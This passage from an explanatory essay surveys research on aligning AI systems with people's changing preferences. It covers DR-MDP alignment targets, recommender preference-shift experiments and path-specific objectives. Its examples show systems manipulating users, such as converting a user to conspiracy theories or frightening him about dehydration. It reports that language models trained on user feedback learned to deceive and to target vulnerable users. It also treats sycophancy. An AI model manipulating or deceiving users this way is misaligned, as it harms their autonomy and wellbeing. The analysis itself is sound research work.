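The philosopher Richard Pettigrew uses a similar calculation to guide decisions in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019). He proposes that when someone's values change over time, a rational choice maximises a weighted sum of the utilities of her past, present and future selves. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) cites this "Aggregate Utility Solution" as part of the case against freezing people's preferences.

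Suppose that Alice has two options. Option A leaves her unchanged and is worth 10 to both her present and her later self. Option B changes her, and is worth 4 to her present self and 12 to the changed one. If the present self has weight $p$ and the later self has weight $1-p$, option B wins when

$$4p + 12(1-p) > 10,$$

that is, when $p < 0.25$. With equal weights, B scores only 8 and she should choose A. Past selves can also count. If a past self agrees with the present one about both options, B wins only if their combined weight is below 0.25.

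These weights can be difficult to choose. If each year of Alice's life counts equally, as might seem fair, an earlier change leaves more selves who approve of it. If she has one year before the change and four after it, her present self gets a weight of only 0.2, and B ranks higher.

The calculation also requires both selves to use the same scale. If the changed Alice is just more effusive and says "12" where her earlier self would have said "9", then B is worse than A for both selves. Some experiences, such as becoming a parent, may be impossible to rate accurately in advance.

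### When someone else produces the later self

The method takes for granted that the 12 is a fact about Alice's future which she has to predict. For an outside party who can change her, the 12 is something to produce. If an advertiser, a government or an AI assistant can create a later Alice who is happy with option B, it may also be able to make her happier still. Let $v$ be what B is worth to the changed self. Option B then wins whenever

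$$p < \frac{v-10}{v-4}.$$

| Worth of B to the changed self | B wins if the present self's weight is below |
|---|---|
| 12 | 0.25 |
| 16 | 0.50 |
| 28 | 0.75 |
| 64 | 0.90 |

The present Alice still rates B at 4. But as long as her later self's rating has some weight, a high enough later rating will override her present preference.

Capping the scale limits the damage. If no option can be worth more than 20 to any self, giving the present self a weight of at least 0.625 is enough to block B. But the cap needs some justification beyond its usefulness here, and it offers no protection if the weight is lower.

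A more direct solution gives no weight to a self that the outside party has produced. B is then worth 4 against 10 and loses. But parents and teachers also produce the people who later thank them, so this rule would ignore the gratitude of a child whose parents made her learn the piano. Kanwal and Tran suggest narrower conditions. People should endorse AI's influence on their preferences after reflection, and that influence should rest on good information and be limited to prevent manipulation. If those conditions decide which selves count, they settle the question before anyone adds up the weights.

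Von Weizsäcker is more relaxed about outside influence. He recalls that Prussia's kings had to induce or force their subjects to eat potatoes, which the subjects later preferred to other staples. He also admires "preference entrepreneurs" such as Steve Jobs, who launch products that most people would have rejected beforehand but later buy. He objects to advertising that keeps people in a situation ranked lower by $V$ than the one they would otherwise have reached, and gives cigarettes as a possible case. This test doesn't depend on how pleased the changed person is, so an advertiser cannot pass it merely by producing a 12. But the test is reliable only if $V$ is. In the example of the meals, a campaign that took Alice from 2 and 12 to 8 and 6 would pass, because the product of the two rises from 24 to 48.

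In *The Normative Co-evolution of the Market Economy and Democracy*, von Weizsäcker (2017) argues that people's influence on one another's preferences is legitimate if it is open to competition. A monopoly over someone's attention is certainly worse than competition for it, and an assistant that Alice consults about everything might come close to having a monopoly over hers. Competition helps less when all the competitors want the same thing, as when rival fast-food chains all encourage her to eat out more often.

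The decision could also stay with the person herself, as choice individualism recommends. Pettigrew's method is for someone choosing her own future, and Alice giving her present self a weight of 0.2 is different from her assistant doing so for her. But Alice chose each step towards 8 fast-food meals a week, so someone who controls the order of the offers can lead her to an outcome she would have refused at the start. Requiring her consent to that outcome before the first step would prevent this, but the same rule would have kept cars in the city centre, since residents opposed the closure until they had lived with it.

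## Which of a person's changing selves an AI system should serve

People can keep revising how they weigh their own past and future selves, but the developer of an AI system has to choose a rule in advance, because training needs a way to score whatever happens to a user. In a 2024 paper, Carroll and colleagues take eight rules that seem reasonable and work out what a system would do to people if it followed each one perfectly. Four of the rules differ only in which self's ratings count: the person's at each moment, at the end, at the beginning, or for the next step alone. The natural-shift, constrained and Pareto targets use what would have happened without the system as a reference point, and the eighth uses a single privileged reward function.

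### A model in which the reward can change

Carroll and colleagues call their model a dynamic-reward Markov decision process, or DR-MDP. An ordinary Markov decision process has one reward function, whereas a DR-MDP has a whole family of them. Its five parts are

$$M = \langle \mathcal{S}, \Theta, \mathcal{A}, \mathcal{T}, \{R_\theta\}_{\theta \in \Theta} \rangle.$$

- $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of states that the outside world can be in.
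- $\Theta$ is the set of cognitive states that the person can be in.
- $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of actions open to the AI system.
- $\mathcal{T}(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$ is the probability that the world and the person move to $s_{t+1}$ and $\theta_{t+1}$, given their present states and the system's action. The system's influence enters here, because $a_t$ can affect $\theta_{t+1}$.
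- $R_\theta(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$ is the rating that the person would give to a step when in cognitive state $\theta$.

In practice, $R_\theta$ is whatever the best available reward-learning method would produce if developers applied it to the person in that state. It can therefore include errors and passing moods as well as settled preferences.

Bob, whom a system can turn into a conspiracy theorist, is about the simplest case. The outside world never changes, and Bob is either in his original state or converted. At each step the system can show him conspiracy theories, which leaves him converted, or leave him alone, which leaves him in his original state. His ratings have the same values as Diana's:

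| | Being left alone | Being shown conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Original Bob | 10 | −100 |
| Converted Bob | −100 | 100 |

Each row applies to every step, including steps when Bob is in the other state. A model that rated each step only by Bob's state at that step would leave out what Bob wants, while in one state, for the steps when he is in the other.

### When no policy suits every self

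A policy $\pi$ is a rule for choosing actions. Over a horizon of $H$ steps, a policy is optimal with respect to $\theta$ if it maximises the expected value of

$$R_\theta(s_0, a_0, s_1) + R_\theta(s_1, a_1, s_2) + \dots + R_\theta(s_{H-1}, a_{H-1}, s_H).$$

The same $\theta$ is used to rate every step, even after the person has changed. Carroll and colleagues call a DR-MDP normatively ambiguous if no single policy is optimal under every $\theta$ the person could reach. Bob's case is ambiguous because his original self would want the system never to show him conspiracy theories, while his converted self would want it always to show them.

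Selves can give very different ratings without any ambiguity, as long as they agree on which policy is best. But ambiguity arises easily under the definition, because it counts every cognitive state that some policy could produce, even if no decent developer would use that policy. Converted Bob counts just because the system is able to create him. A more persuasive system could produce more such states, and each is another self that might disagree.

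To get a single answer, the developer has to choose an alignment target, which is a function $U(\xi)$ that scores the whole history $\xi$ of the world, the person and the system's actions. Carroll and colleagues test their candidate functions on Bob and on Derek, whom they adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if being one would not make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. If he becomes a poet, he will dislike the life.

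| Target | What the system maximises | What it does to original Bob | What it does to Derek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | $\sum_t R_{\theta_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$ | Converts him, if the horizon is at least three steps | Leaves him alone |
| Final reward | $\sum_t R_{\theta_H}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$ | Converts him | Makes him a poet, then stops encouraging him at the last step |
| Initial reward | $\sum_t R_{\theta_0}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$ | Leaves him alone | Makes him a poet and keeps him one |
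| Myopic reward | $R_{\theta_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$, for the present step only | Leaves him alone | May encourage him to become a poet |

### Rating each moment as it comes

The real-time target scores each step by the ratings of the person who lives through it. This is appealing because nobody else experiences that moment. It also gives a sensible answer for Derek, whose unhappiness as a poet lowers the score by 10 at every step.

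With Bob, the first step of influence costs 100, because original Bob is the one who rates it. Each later step earns 100 from converted Bob. Over two steps the total is −100 + 100 = 0, and leaving him alone is better at 10 + 10 = 20. Over three steps, influence earns 100 and leaving him alone earns 30. In general the comparison is between $100(H-2)$ and $10H$, so by ten steps influence is ahead by 800 to 100. (An appendix table in the paper lists influence as optimal for Bob at every horizon, but these ratings and the main text both put the change at three steps.)

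A stronger objection from original Bob would only delay his conversion. If he rated the first step at −1,000, converting him would still be the higher-scoring choice from the thirteenth step onwards.

A defender of the real-time target might answer that if original Bob really objects to a lifetime of conspiracy theories, he should rate the first step low enough to outweigh everything that follows. Carroll and colleagues reply that converted Bob could then raise his own ratings to compensate, and original Bob could respond in turn, without end. The defender could instead insist that the ratings are accurate and that converted Bob's satisfaction outweighs original Bob's objection. But that assumes welfare adds up over time and that the two Bobs' ratings are on the same scale, and philosophers and economists dispute both assumptions.

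The problem with scales can arise even when the selves agree. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, a person initially rates being left alone at 5 and being influenced at 0. Once influenced, they rate being left alone at 25 and being influenced at 20. Both selves prefer being left alone, so there is no normative ambiguity. Yet over three steps, leaving the person alone earns only 15, while influencing them twice and then stopping earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. A system that maximizes total reward therefore overrides a preference both selves share, because the influenced self rates both options higher. Someone could argue that the influenced self is happier and that the system has done well. On that view, the target is how high a rating the system can get the person to give, rather than what the person wants at any time.

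### Waiting for the verdict, or looking one step ahead

The final-reward target relies on the judgment of the person's last self, who seems well placed to judge because people often understand an experience better once it is over. This makes sense if the person's views have matured on their own, but if the system has formed those views, it has also shaped how its own actions are judged. With Bob, this happens even at a horizon of one step. Converting him earns 100, because converted Bob approves of it in hindsight, while leaving him alone earns 10. The calculation doesn't include original Bob's objection.

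Suppose that ambitious Derek rates each step of a poet's life at 10 (an invented figure), unhappy Derek rates it at −10, and both rate any other step at 0. Over ten steps, he could spend nine as a poet. If the assistant encourages him to the end, he looks back as an unhappy poet and the total is −90. If it stops encouraging him at the last step, he gives up poetry, his ambition returns, and he looks back on the same nine steps with a total of 90. The best policy under this target is therefore to keep him unhappy for as long as possible and restore his old outlook just before he looks back.

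Myopic reward takes the opposite approach and makes the system ignore the future, so it has no incentive to change later ratings. It leaves original Bob alone, since 10 is more than −100. But if a friend has already converted Bob, showing him more conspiracy theories scores 100 and leaving him alone scores −100, so the system keeps him converted. It also has no incentive to avoid encouraging Derek, whose unhappiness begins only in a later step. Myopia also makes a system less useful. A tutor that chose every remark for its immediate reward could not plan to teach a difficult subject in stages.

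### Holding people to where they started

The initial-reward target uses the person's first reward function throughout. Later changes of mind cannot alter this standard, so the system may seem to have no reason to cause them. This is the most natural way to protect original Bob, and it works as long as he starts out unconverted.

If the user starts out believing conspiracy theories, the system shows them to him at every step. If he somehow stops believing them, it converts him again, regardless of what he now wants. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in". They also describe Charlie, who uses a therapy chatbot and initially endorses some unhealthy patterns of thought. A chatbot trained to satisfy Charlie's initial ratings would probably encourage these patterns, even if he would otherwise have come to question them.

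An AI system can also cause lock-in by preventing experiences that would change a person's values. Carroll and colleagues imagine a human and a robot playing Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game in which players put onions into pots and carry finished soups on plates. In their version, doing either job makes the human enjoy it more. Suppose the human starts out caring only about the score and about plates, and is about to drop a nearby onion into a pot. This would help the score, but it would also make the human start to enjoy handling onions and then carry fewer plates. A robot that serves the original human therefore has a reason to block the onion. A robot with the real-time target would instead block the plates until the human learned to like handling onions, because each soup takes three onions and only one plate.

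More surprisingly, serving the initial self can push a person away from that self. Ambitious Derek wants to be a poet, but becoming one turns him into someone who hates it. Initial Derek rates nine steps of poetry at 90 in the invented ratings above, while Derek rates them at −90 as he lives through them. The assistant would still encourage him if his misery were a hundred times worse, because his misery isn't part of the target.

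A less plausible example shows the same thing without any grand ambition. A man drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two, but always drinks one less than he aims for. An assistant can make him so anxious about dehydration that he aims for three. He then drinks two, as he originally wanted. His original self rates this at 0, the best possible score, but his anxious self rates it at −5.

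One possible fix is for the assistant to recalculate its plan at every step from the person's current ratings. Carroll and colleagues suggest that this may be close to what Parfit called the present-aim theory, on which it is rational to act on one's present aims without giving special weight to future ones. An unhappy Derek could then give up poetry, but if giving it up revived his ambition, the assistant would encourage him again. The fix would not help the converted Bob, because his present ratings favour more of the same.

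### What training methods already aim at

Developers rarely choose among these targets explicitly. Carroll and colleagues argue that training methods determine the target, depending on when people give their ratings and how far ahead the system plans.

Recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning to maximise engagement over time are the clearest match for real-time reward. Each click comes from the user as they are at that moment, so the total number of clicks is a sum of ratings by successive selves. A recommender therefore scores higher if it can steer users towards interests that produce more clicks. Most recommenders in use when the paper appeared chose each item for its immediate engagement, which is closer to the myopic target.

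A static reward model can lead to the initial-reward target when developers first learn what a user wants, then train a system to maximise that fixed reward over long simulated conversations. Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from a person's behaviour, fits the same pattern if giving the demonstrations does not change the person.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback fits more than one target, depending on what counts as a step. If each step is one token (a word or part of a word), the annotator reads the whole answer before judging it, as in final reward. If each step is a complete reply, standard training maximises only the reward for the next reply and so resembles the myopic target. Kanwal and Tran summarise the method as favouring later or retrospective evaluations, which is right only if each step is a token. Two variants would be easier to classify: adding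 up thumbs-up ratings on every reply in a conversation would give real-time reward, and using one rating for the whole conversation would give final reward.

The final-reward reading offers an explanation of sycophancy, since a model can gain by winning the annotator over with flattery, by sounding authoritative, or by hiding unwelcome information. But to fit this into a DR-MDP, Carroll and colleagues must treat the annotator's opinion of an answer as a preference that shifts with every token, which they admit stretches the idea. And because annotators may not be the system's users, sycophancy doesn't show that training rewards lasting changes in what users value.

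All these matches require some idealisation. Carroll and colleagues assume that the system's information reveals the person's cognitive state, that different people change in the same ways, and that training covers enough states for the system to generalise. Without these assumptions, a learned reward function is likely to be a jumble of ratings from many people at many times. Carroll and colleagues expect that this would also create incentives for the system to influence people, since the jumble would encode the right compromise only by luck.

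### Long horizons and short ones

Bob's conversion became worthwhile only at the third step. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result about real-time reward, for cases where the person has only two possible reward functions, actions have predictable effects, and the change from one to the other is permanent. Let $\theta_0$ be the original cognitive state, $\theta_\Delta$ the changed one, and $s'_\Delta$ the state of the world just after the change. Let $\bar{r}(\pi, s, \theta)$ be the average real-time reward per step that policy $\pi$ earns in the long run, starting from $s$ and $\theta$, and let $\Pi_0$ be the set of policies that never change the person. Suppose that for some policy $\pi$ and some $\varepsilon > 0$,

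$$\bar{r}(\pi, s'_\Delta, \theta_\Delta) - \max_{\pi' \in \Pi_0} \bar{r}(\pi', s_0, \theta_0) > \varepsilon.$$

Then, once the horizon is long enough, every policy that maximises real-time reward changes the person.

A system that plans far enough ahead will change a person if it can keep the changed person even slightly more satisfied on average than the original. The loss from making the change happens only once, while the advantage grows with every further step. The theorem's condition doesn't consider what the original person thinks of the changed life. The theorem doesn't strictly cover Bob, who recovers when the system leaves him alone, but the arithmetic is similar. In the long run, the system scores 100 per step if he is converted and 10 if he isn't.

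Clickbait shows that shorter horizons are not always better. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a trusting reader rates ordinary news at 5 and clickbait at 8, but clickbait leaves the reader disillusioned, and a disillusioned reader rates news at only 2. A recommender that plans one step ahead shows clickbait. One that plans two steps ahead gets 8 + 2 = 10 by showing clickbait first and 5 + 8 = 13 by showing news first, so it starts with news. If it replans two steps ahead after every step, it keeps showing news, because each new plan puts clickbait second. Carroll and colleagues report that avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

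However, lengthening the horizon to get rid of clickbait might let a recommender discover ways of making users addicted, which take longer to produce a reward. A given kind of influence also need not have a single threshold horizon above which it is optimal. In one constructed example, influence yields a reward of −10 at each of the first two steps, then 9, 8, 7 and so on, while leaving the person alone yields 1 at every step. Influence is the better choice only for horizons of 6 to 15 steps. In an even more contrived case, influence is optimal at every odd horizon and suboptimal at every even one. Developers therefore cannot find a safe horizon without knowing which kinds of influence are possible in their setting.

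It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system is planning. Carroll and colleagues consider a recommender that picks one video at a time, choosing whichever has the highest predicted watch time for the whole session. It looks myopic, but if developers repeatedly deploy it, record how long sessions last and retrain its predictions, each round improves its choices by accounting for what happens later in the session. With accurate enough predictions, it ends up with the same policy as a system that planned the whole session. Real recommenders are messier, and Carroll and colleagues leave open how much this weakens the effect.

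### How far the argument reaches

Bob, Derek and the others are toy cases with made-up ratings. As counterexamples, they are enough to show that none of the four targets is safe everywhere, but they can't show how often real systems would face such cases or how strongly people would respond.

The analysis also assumes that developers know every reward function a person could have and how the person moves between them. In practice they would have to learn both, which would be very difficult, so any positive use of the model is harder. The assumption does strengthen the negative result, because the targets fail even when the system has perfect information about people's ratings.

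Bob is also a less clear example of changing values. Someone who comes to believe in conspiracies has changed his beliefs, but perhaps not his values. If those beliefs are false, a developer could discount the ratings Bob gives after his conversion. Carroll and colleagues mention the option of scoring every step as the person would rate it with correct beliefs, and they think belief changes should generally not count as reward changes. They keep beliefs inside $\theta$ because current methods of learning rewards cannot reliably separate them out. Derek's case is harder because correcting his beliefs would not obviously settle whether ambition or happiness should guide his assistant.

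The most important omission from the DR-MDP is meta-preferences. Its reward functions rate what happens in the world, but not changes from one reward function to another. Original Bob can rate being shown conspiracy theories at −100, but he can't separately object to becoming a believer, or say that he would accept the change if he reached it through his own research. Carroll and colleagues suggest that letting reward functions rate these changes would help capture autonomy and the legitimacy of influence.

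In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained language models on feedback from simulated users to test whether the incentives would appear in practice. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving properly with everyone else. This is much stronger evidence than Bob's arithmetic that models can learn such strategies in training. But because the users were simulated, the experiment did not measure how far real people's values would move.

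*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) separates changes in belief from what it calls genuine value change. If people's preferences change only because they learn more, a system can aim at what they would prefer if they were better informed. That target is no longer enough when their informed preferences also change, through drift, choice or personal transformation. *Pluralistic Alignment Over Time* (2024) considers groups, whose overall preferences an AI system could alter by changing the preferences of enough members or by affecting who belongs to the group. A change in membership can shift the majority view without anyone changing their mind, which has no equivalent for a single person.

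Kanwal and Tran (2026) build most directly on the DR-MDP. They track beliefs separately from preferences, and distinguish the system's actions from the design of the interaction, such as how it frames options. They also turn meta-preferences into explicit constraints on what the system may do. One of these, reflective endorsement, requires that

$$D_{\text{refl}}(\tau; \theta_T) \le \varepsilon_{\text{refl}},$$

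where $D_{\text{refl}}$ measures how dissatisfied the person is with the whole history $\tau$ when looking back from their last preference state $\theta_T$, and $\varepsilon_{\text{refl}}$ is the most dissatisfaction allowed. On its own, this constraint has the same weakness as final reward. A system could satisfy it by converting Bob at the first step and keeping him converted, since converted Bob would not want any of it to have gone differently. The protection has to come from their other constraints, which include limits on how much the system may shift a person's preferences or beliefs in the first place.

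## Limiting how far a system may change what people want

A developer could try to prevent or limit the system's effect on what people want, rather than choose among a person's possible selves. The system would still help people get what they want. Because people also change for other reasons, the developer needs some account of how they would have developed without the system.

### Influence as a departure from inaction

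In their 2024 paper, Carroll and colleagues assume that the system can always do nothing. The inaction policy, $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ (for "no operation"), does nothing at every step. Let $\xi^\theta = (\theta_0, \dots, \theta_{H-1})$ be the sequence of cognitive states that a person passes through. Chance affects how people develop, so the inaction policy gives a probability distribution over such sequences, which Carroll and colleagues call the natural reward evolution. A policy $\pi$ influences the person if

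$$\mathbb{P}(\xi^\theta \mid \pi) \neq \mathbb{P}(\xi^\theta \mid \pi_{\text{noop}}).$$

A target creates an incentive for influence if every policy that is optimal under it influences the person.

Influence in this sense can be good or bad. A tutor who gets a bored pupil interested in chemistry has influenced the pupil. If Alice would have lost interest in her diet anyway, an assistant that helps her keep to it may be influencing her, while one that just lets her lose interest is not. The definition is all-or-nothing, so even the slightest shift counts as influence.

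### Scoring by the self who never met the system

The natural-shift target scores each step by the preferences that the person would have had at that point under inaction:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \sum_{\theta} \mathbb{P}(\theta_t = \theta \mid \pi_{\text{noop}})\, R_\theta(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})\right].$$

For example, Charlie's therapy chatbot can encourage his unhealthy patterns of thought. Suppose, with invented numbers, that he rates this encouragement at 10 while he endorses the patterns and at −20 once he has come to question them, and that he rates no encouragement at 0. If there is a 10% chance that without the chatbot he would have come to question them by the first month, encouragement in that month scores 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7. If the chance is 60% by the sixth month, encouragement then scores 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 20 = −8. The chatbot should stop once the chance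 passes one third, because the score then falls below 0.

This target allows Charlie's outlook to change. The chatbot also cannot raise its score by changing his mind, because the ratings come from a version of Charlie who never used it.

But the real Charlie has to live with the results. In the clickbait example, a trusting reader rates clickbait above ordinary news, and would have stayed trusting with a plain news feed. The natural-shift target therefore scores every step by a trusting reader's ratings, so the best policy is to show clickbait every time, even after the actual reader has become disillusioned. Derek's assistant makes the same mistake when it keeps him in a life of poetry that only his ambitious self would enjoy. Natural development can also be bad in itself. If Bob's friends were about to turn him into a conspiracy theorist, the system would aim to satisfy the preferences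 of the conspiracy theorist he would have become.

### Ruling out influence altogether

Carroll and colleagues also consider a target that forbids influence and then maximises real-time reward:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\left[G \mid \pi\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{P}(\xi^\theta \mid \pi) = \mathbb{P}(\xi^\theta \mid \pi_{\text{noop}}).$$

Here $G$ is the total real-time reward, so the ratings now come from the actual person at each moment. The constraint stops the system from changing people to get higher ratings, so the reader gets ordinary news and the assistant leaves Derek alone.

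A system with this target can do very little. In most of Carroll and colleagues' examples, inaction is the only policy the target recommends. Diana's AI trainer can't nudge her off the sofa, because any nudge would energise her and so change her ratings. A therapist or careers adviser who had to obey the same rule could hardly do the job. The constraint better suits a system whose useful work barely affects what people care about, such as one that fills in tax forms.

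### Giving every self a veto

Carroll and colleagues' third proposal, ParetoUD, allows influence when none of a person's possible selves would be worse off for it. Let $EU_\theta(\pi)$ be the expected total of the ratings that self $\theta$ gives to policy $\pi$. The policy is unambiguously desirable (the "UD" in the name) if

$$EU_\theta(\pi) \geq EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad \text{for every } \theta \in \Theta.$$

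The system then chooses a Pareto-efficient policy from those that pass, meaning that none of the others would be better for one self without being worse for another.

Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with Taylor, who can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. An AI system can talk Taylor into either career or leave Taylor stuck. The following ratings are invented, but fit the example:

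| | Stay stuck | Become a cook | Become a teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undecided Taylor | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Taylor as a cook | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Taylor as a teacher | 0 | 5 | 10 |

The selves disagree about which career is best, but they all prefer either career to being stuck, so the system may encourage either one. Because every comparison is made within a row, the selves need not use the same scale, as they would for any method that adds up their ratings.

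The trouble is that $\Theta$ contains every self that any policy could produce. Suppose the system could also talk Taylor into loving an aimless life, and that this Taylor would rate being stuck at 10 and both careers at 0. This self would veto both careers even if the system never produced it. A more persuasive system can produce more selves, each with a veto, so it may have fewer permissible actions.

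A single objecting self is often enough to block a policy. When Diana is tired, she wants to be left alone, so her tired self vetoes every nudge. Her energised self hates being left alone but can't veto inaction, because the test compares each policy with inaction, and inaction always ties with itself. When the selves disagree sharply, inaction may be the only policy left. Kanwal and Tran expect this to happen often in real settings. Carroll and colleagues reply that if none of a system's possible actions would be acceptable to all of a person's selves, developers should perhaps ask whether to build it at all. That question is fair for a system that spreads conspiracy theories but too harsh for one that acts as a personal trainer.

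ParetoUD isn't always cautious, either. In the example of the man who drinks one unit of water less than he aims for, it allows the assistant to frighten him about dehydration so that he drinks two units instead of one. All his possible selves prefer two units to one. Anxiety makes the frightened self less happy, but it lowers his ratings of both amounts equally, so it doesn't affect the comparison. He can't object to becoming anxious, just as Bob can't object to the change itself when he becomes a believer.

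### What counts as doing nothing

All three targets need an inaction policy, and it is often unclear what that would be. A recommender, for example, has to show something. In the clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues treat ordinary news as inaction because a site that ranks items by users' votes, such as Reddit, would show it by default. They call this choice somewhat arbitrary. If clickbait were the default, a recommender that showed news and kept its readers' trust would count as influencing them.

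Inaction is no easier to define for a chatbot. Without her assistant, Alice might ask a friend, search the web or use a rival company's assistant, and each could leave her with different preferences. A more basic objection is that no baseline free of technology exists. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge the practical difficulty and suggest that developers be especially careful about influence where inaction is hard to define. This advice is sensible, but it doesn't give developers a way to measure how much influence a system has had.

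Switching off a system that people have used for years will not return them to who they would have been without it. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) point out that earlier recommenders may already have pushed users to extremes, and that a forecast starting from today's preferences would miss this. They propose using a model to infer from a user's history what the user preferred at the start, and then to simulate how those preferences would have developed with a different recommender. The accuracy of the result depends on how well the model represents the way people change.

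### Penalising shifts in a simulated recommender

In their 2022 paper, Carroll and colleagues replace the ban on influence with a penalty. They tested the penalty on simulated users because nobody can check whether an estimate of real users' preferences is correct.

The simulation represents a user's preferences $u_t$ and chosen item $x_t$ as arrows. Engagement, $u_t^\top x_t$, is high when the two point the same way. Users see a list of items and tend to pick the more engaging ones. Their preferences then change by a rule adapted from Bernheim, Braghieri and colleagues' theory of chosen preferences. In that theory, people move towards preferences they expect to be easier to satisfy, but also give weight to their present ones. All users started with preferences near 130° on a circle. The researchers made users' choices more predictable around 80° and 270°. Predictable users are easier to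 engage, so this gave a recommender an incentive to move people there.

To estimate preference shifts before deploying a recommender, the researchers trained a model on 7,500 ten-step histories and kept 2,500 more for testing. The model received only the lists and the choices, the same data a real company would have. Using an assumed link between preferences and choices, it learned to infer each user's preferences and predict their next choice. To forecast the effect of a new recommender, the researchers had it offer the model a list, drew a choice from the model's prediction, added that choice to the history and repeated the process. On the test histories, the model inferred preferences about as well as a method that was given the true rules for how preferences change.

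The researchers then needed a baseline. Ideally, they would have compared each user with someone who could survey all the available content and decide freely how to develop. As a stand-in, they used a recommender that picks items at random. The penalised recommender maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \left(u_t^\top x_t + u_0^\top x_t + (u_t^{\text{rnd}})^\top x_t\right)\right],$$

where $u_0$ stands for the user's initial preferences and $u_t^{\text{rnd}}$ for those the user would have developed with the random recommender. The same items therefore have to appeal to three versions of the user, with equal weight. The table shows average scores over 1,000 simulated users when the researchers trained and judged the recommenders with the true rules. The "short-sighted" recommenders consider only the next step.

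| Recommender | By present preferences | By initial preferences | By preferences under random recommendations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-term, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Short-sighted, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-term, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without the penalty, the long-term recommender got the most engagement by steering users into one region of the circle, where they enjoyed items that their initial selves would have rated slightly below zero. The penalty largely stopped this but cut engagement from 7.49 to 5.28. It would be hard to persuade a company that depends on advertising to accept a loss of about 30%, though Carroll and colleagues describe it as slight.

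The penalised recommenders had been trained to maximise the same total used to score them, so their high scores show that the training worked, not that users were better off. The baseline of random recommendations was not neutral either, because preferences under it drifted towards the region opposite the one the unpenalised recommenders favoured.

A real developer would not know the true rules and would have to rely on the learned model. When the researchers trained the long-term recommenders on that model, the penalty still raised the true total from 3.36 to 15.52. The model's estimates were 7.17 without the penalty and 15.15 with it. These estimates put the two recommenders in the right order, but the estimate for the more harmful one was over twice its true score. That error would matter to a developer deciding whether a recommender was safe enough to release, rather than which of two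 was safer.

Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they designed the setting so that the recommender would benefit from manipulating users, and that real people's preferences probably change in more complicated ways. The experiment is evidence that developers could estimate and reduce preference shifts if they had a good model of users, but it doesn't measure how much any real recommender shifts preferences.

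### Removing the incentive

A penalty for moving people away from their initial preferences can reward a system for keeping those preferences from changing. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, try to give the system no reason to change people's preferences or to preserve them. They call a part of the world, such as a person's political beliefs, "delicate" if it is hard to say what state it should be in and easy to do harm by deliberately manipulating it.

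Their method starts from a causal diagram. For a news recommender, it could have four boxes: the recommendation, the reader's loyalty to the site, the reader's preferences, and the reward from clicks. Arrows run from the recommendation to loyalty and to preferences, and from each of these to the reward. The recommender can get more clicks either by making readers more loyal or by changing what they like. Farquhar and colleagues consider it fair to build loyalty through good service, but not to change preferences. During training they cut the arrow from the recommendation to preferences, along with any arrow from loyalty to preferences, so that the recommendation can't affect preferences indirectly. This removes the incentive to control preferences, which requires a path from the recommendation through preferences to the reward.

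In practice, the training process scores each action $a$ by

$$\mathcal{U}_{\pi,\, \mathbf{Z}_{\bar a},\, a},$$

which is the total reward if the system takes action $a$ now and follows policy $\pi$ afterwards, while the delicate state $\mathbf{Z}$ develops as it would have under a default action $\bar a$. The default can come from a policy that the designers trust or from a forecast of how the delicate state tends to develop. The simplest option is to freeze the delicate state as it is now.

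In a small test of this approach, an agent has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns a reward of 1. The short path earns 10, but someone is standing on it. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river and takes the short path. An agent trained with a path-specific objective plans as though the person will stay put whatever it does, so it takes the long path. But if the person ends up in the river by accident, it takes the short one. Similarly, a recommender that plans as though Bob's preferences will stay the same whatever it recommends has no reason to convert him to conspiracy theories, but it would serve them to him if a friend had already converted him.

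A system with no incentive to change users' preferences can still change them. Farquhar and colleagues also ran a simulation with ten types of user and ten types of article, in which users grow fonder of whatever topics they see. Their method slowed but did not stop the drift in preferences, with no meaningful loss of accuracy. Even random recommendations caused some drift, and accurate ones caused more because they kept showing people the same topics.

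The method is therefore safe only if the delicate state is "stable", meaning that accidental effects on it are unlikely to be bad. Farquhar and colleagues compare this to a puzzle box that opens when pressed in the right places but stays shut however much someone fumbles with it. They suggest that political preferences may be fairly stable, since these already withstand pressure from many sides. But they also describe a user who would be radicalised by the content they find most interesting. A recommender that is good at finding interesting content would radicalise this user even if it had no incentive to do so. They say that stability is hard to prove, and that deciding what counts as delicate is a complicated ethical decision.

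### Governing influence instead of avoiding it

Kanwal and Tran regard the attempt to prevent AI systems from influencing preferences as unrealistic. Their *Constructive Alignment* accepts influence and tries to govern it. The preference state $\theta_t$ has four layers, from immediate wants up to abstract values. The system estimates the person's true well-being over a whole history $\tau$ and tries to increase it, subject to five constraints:

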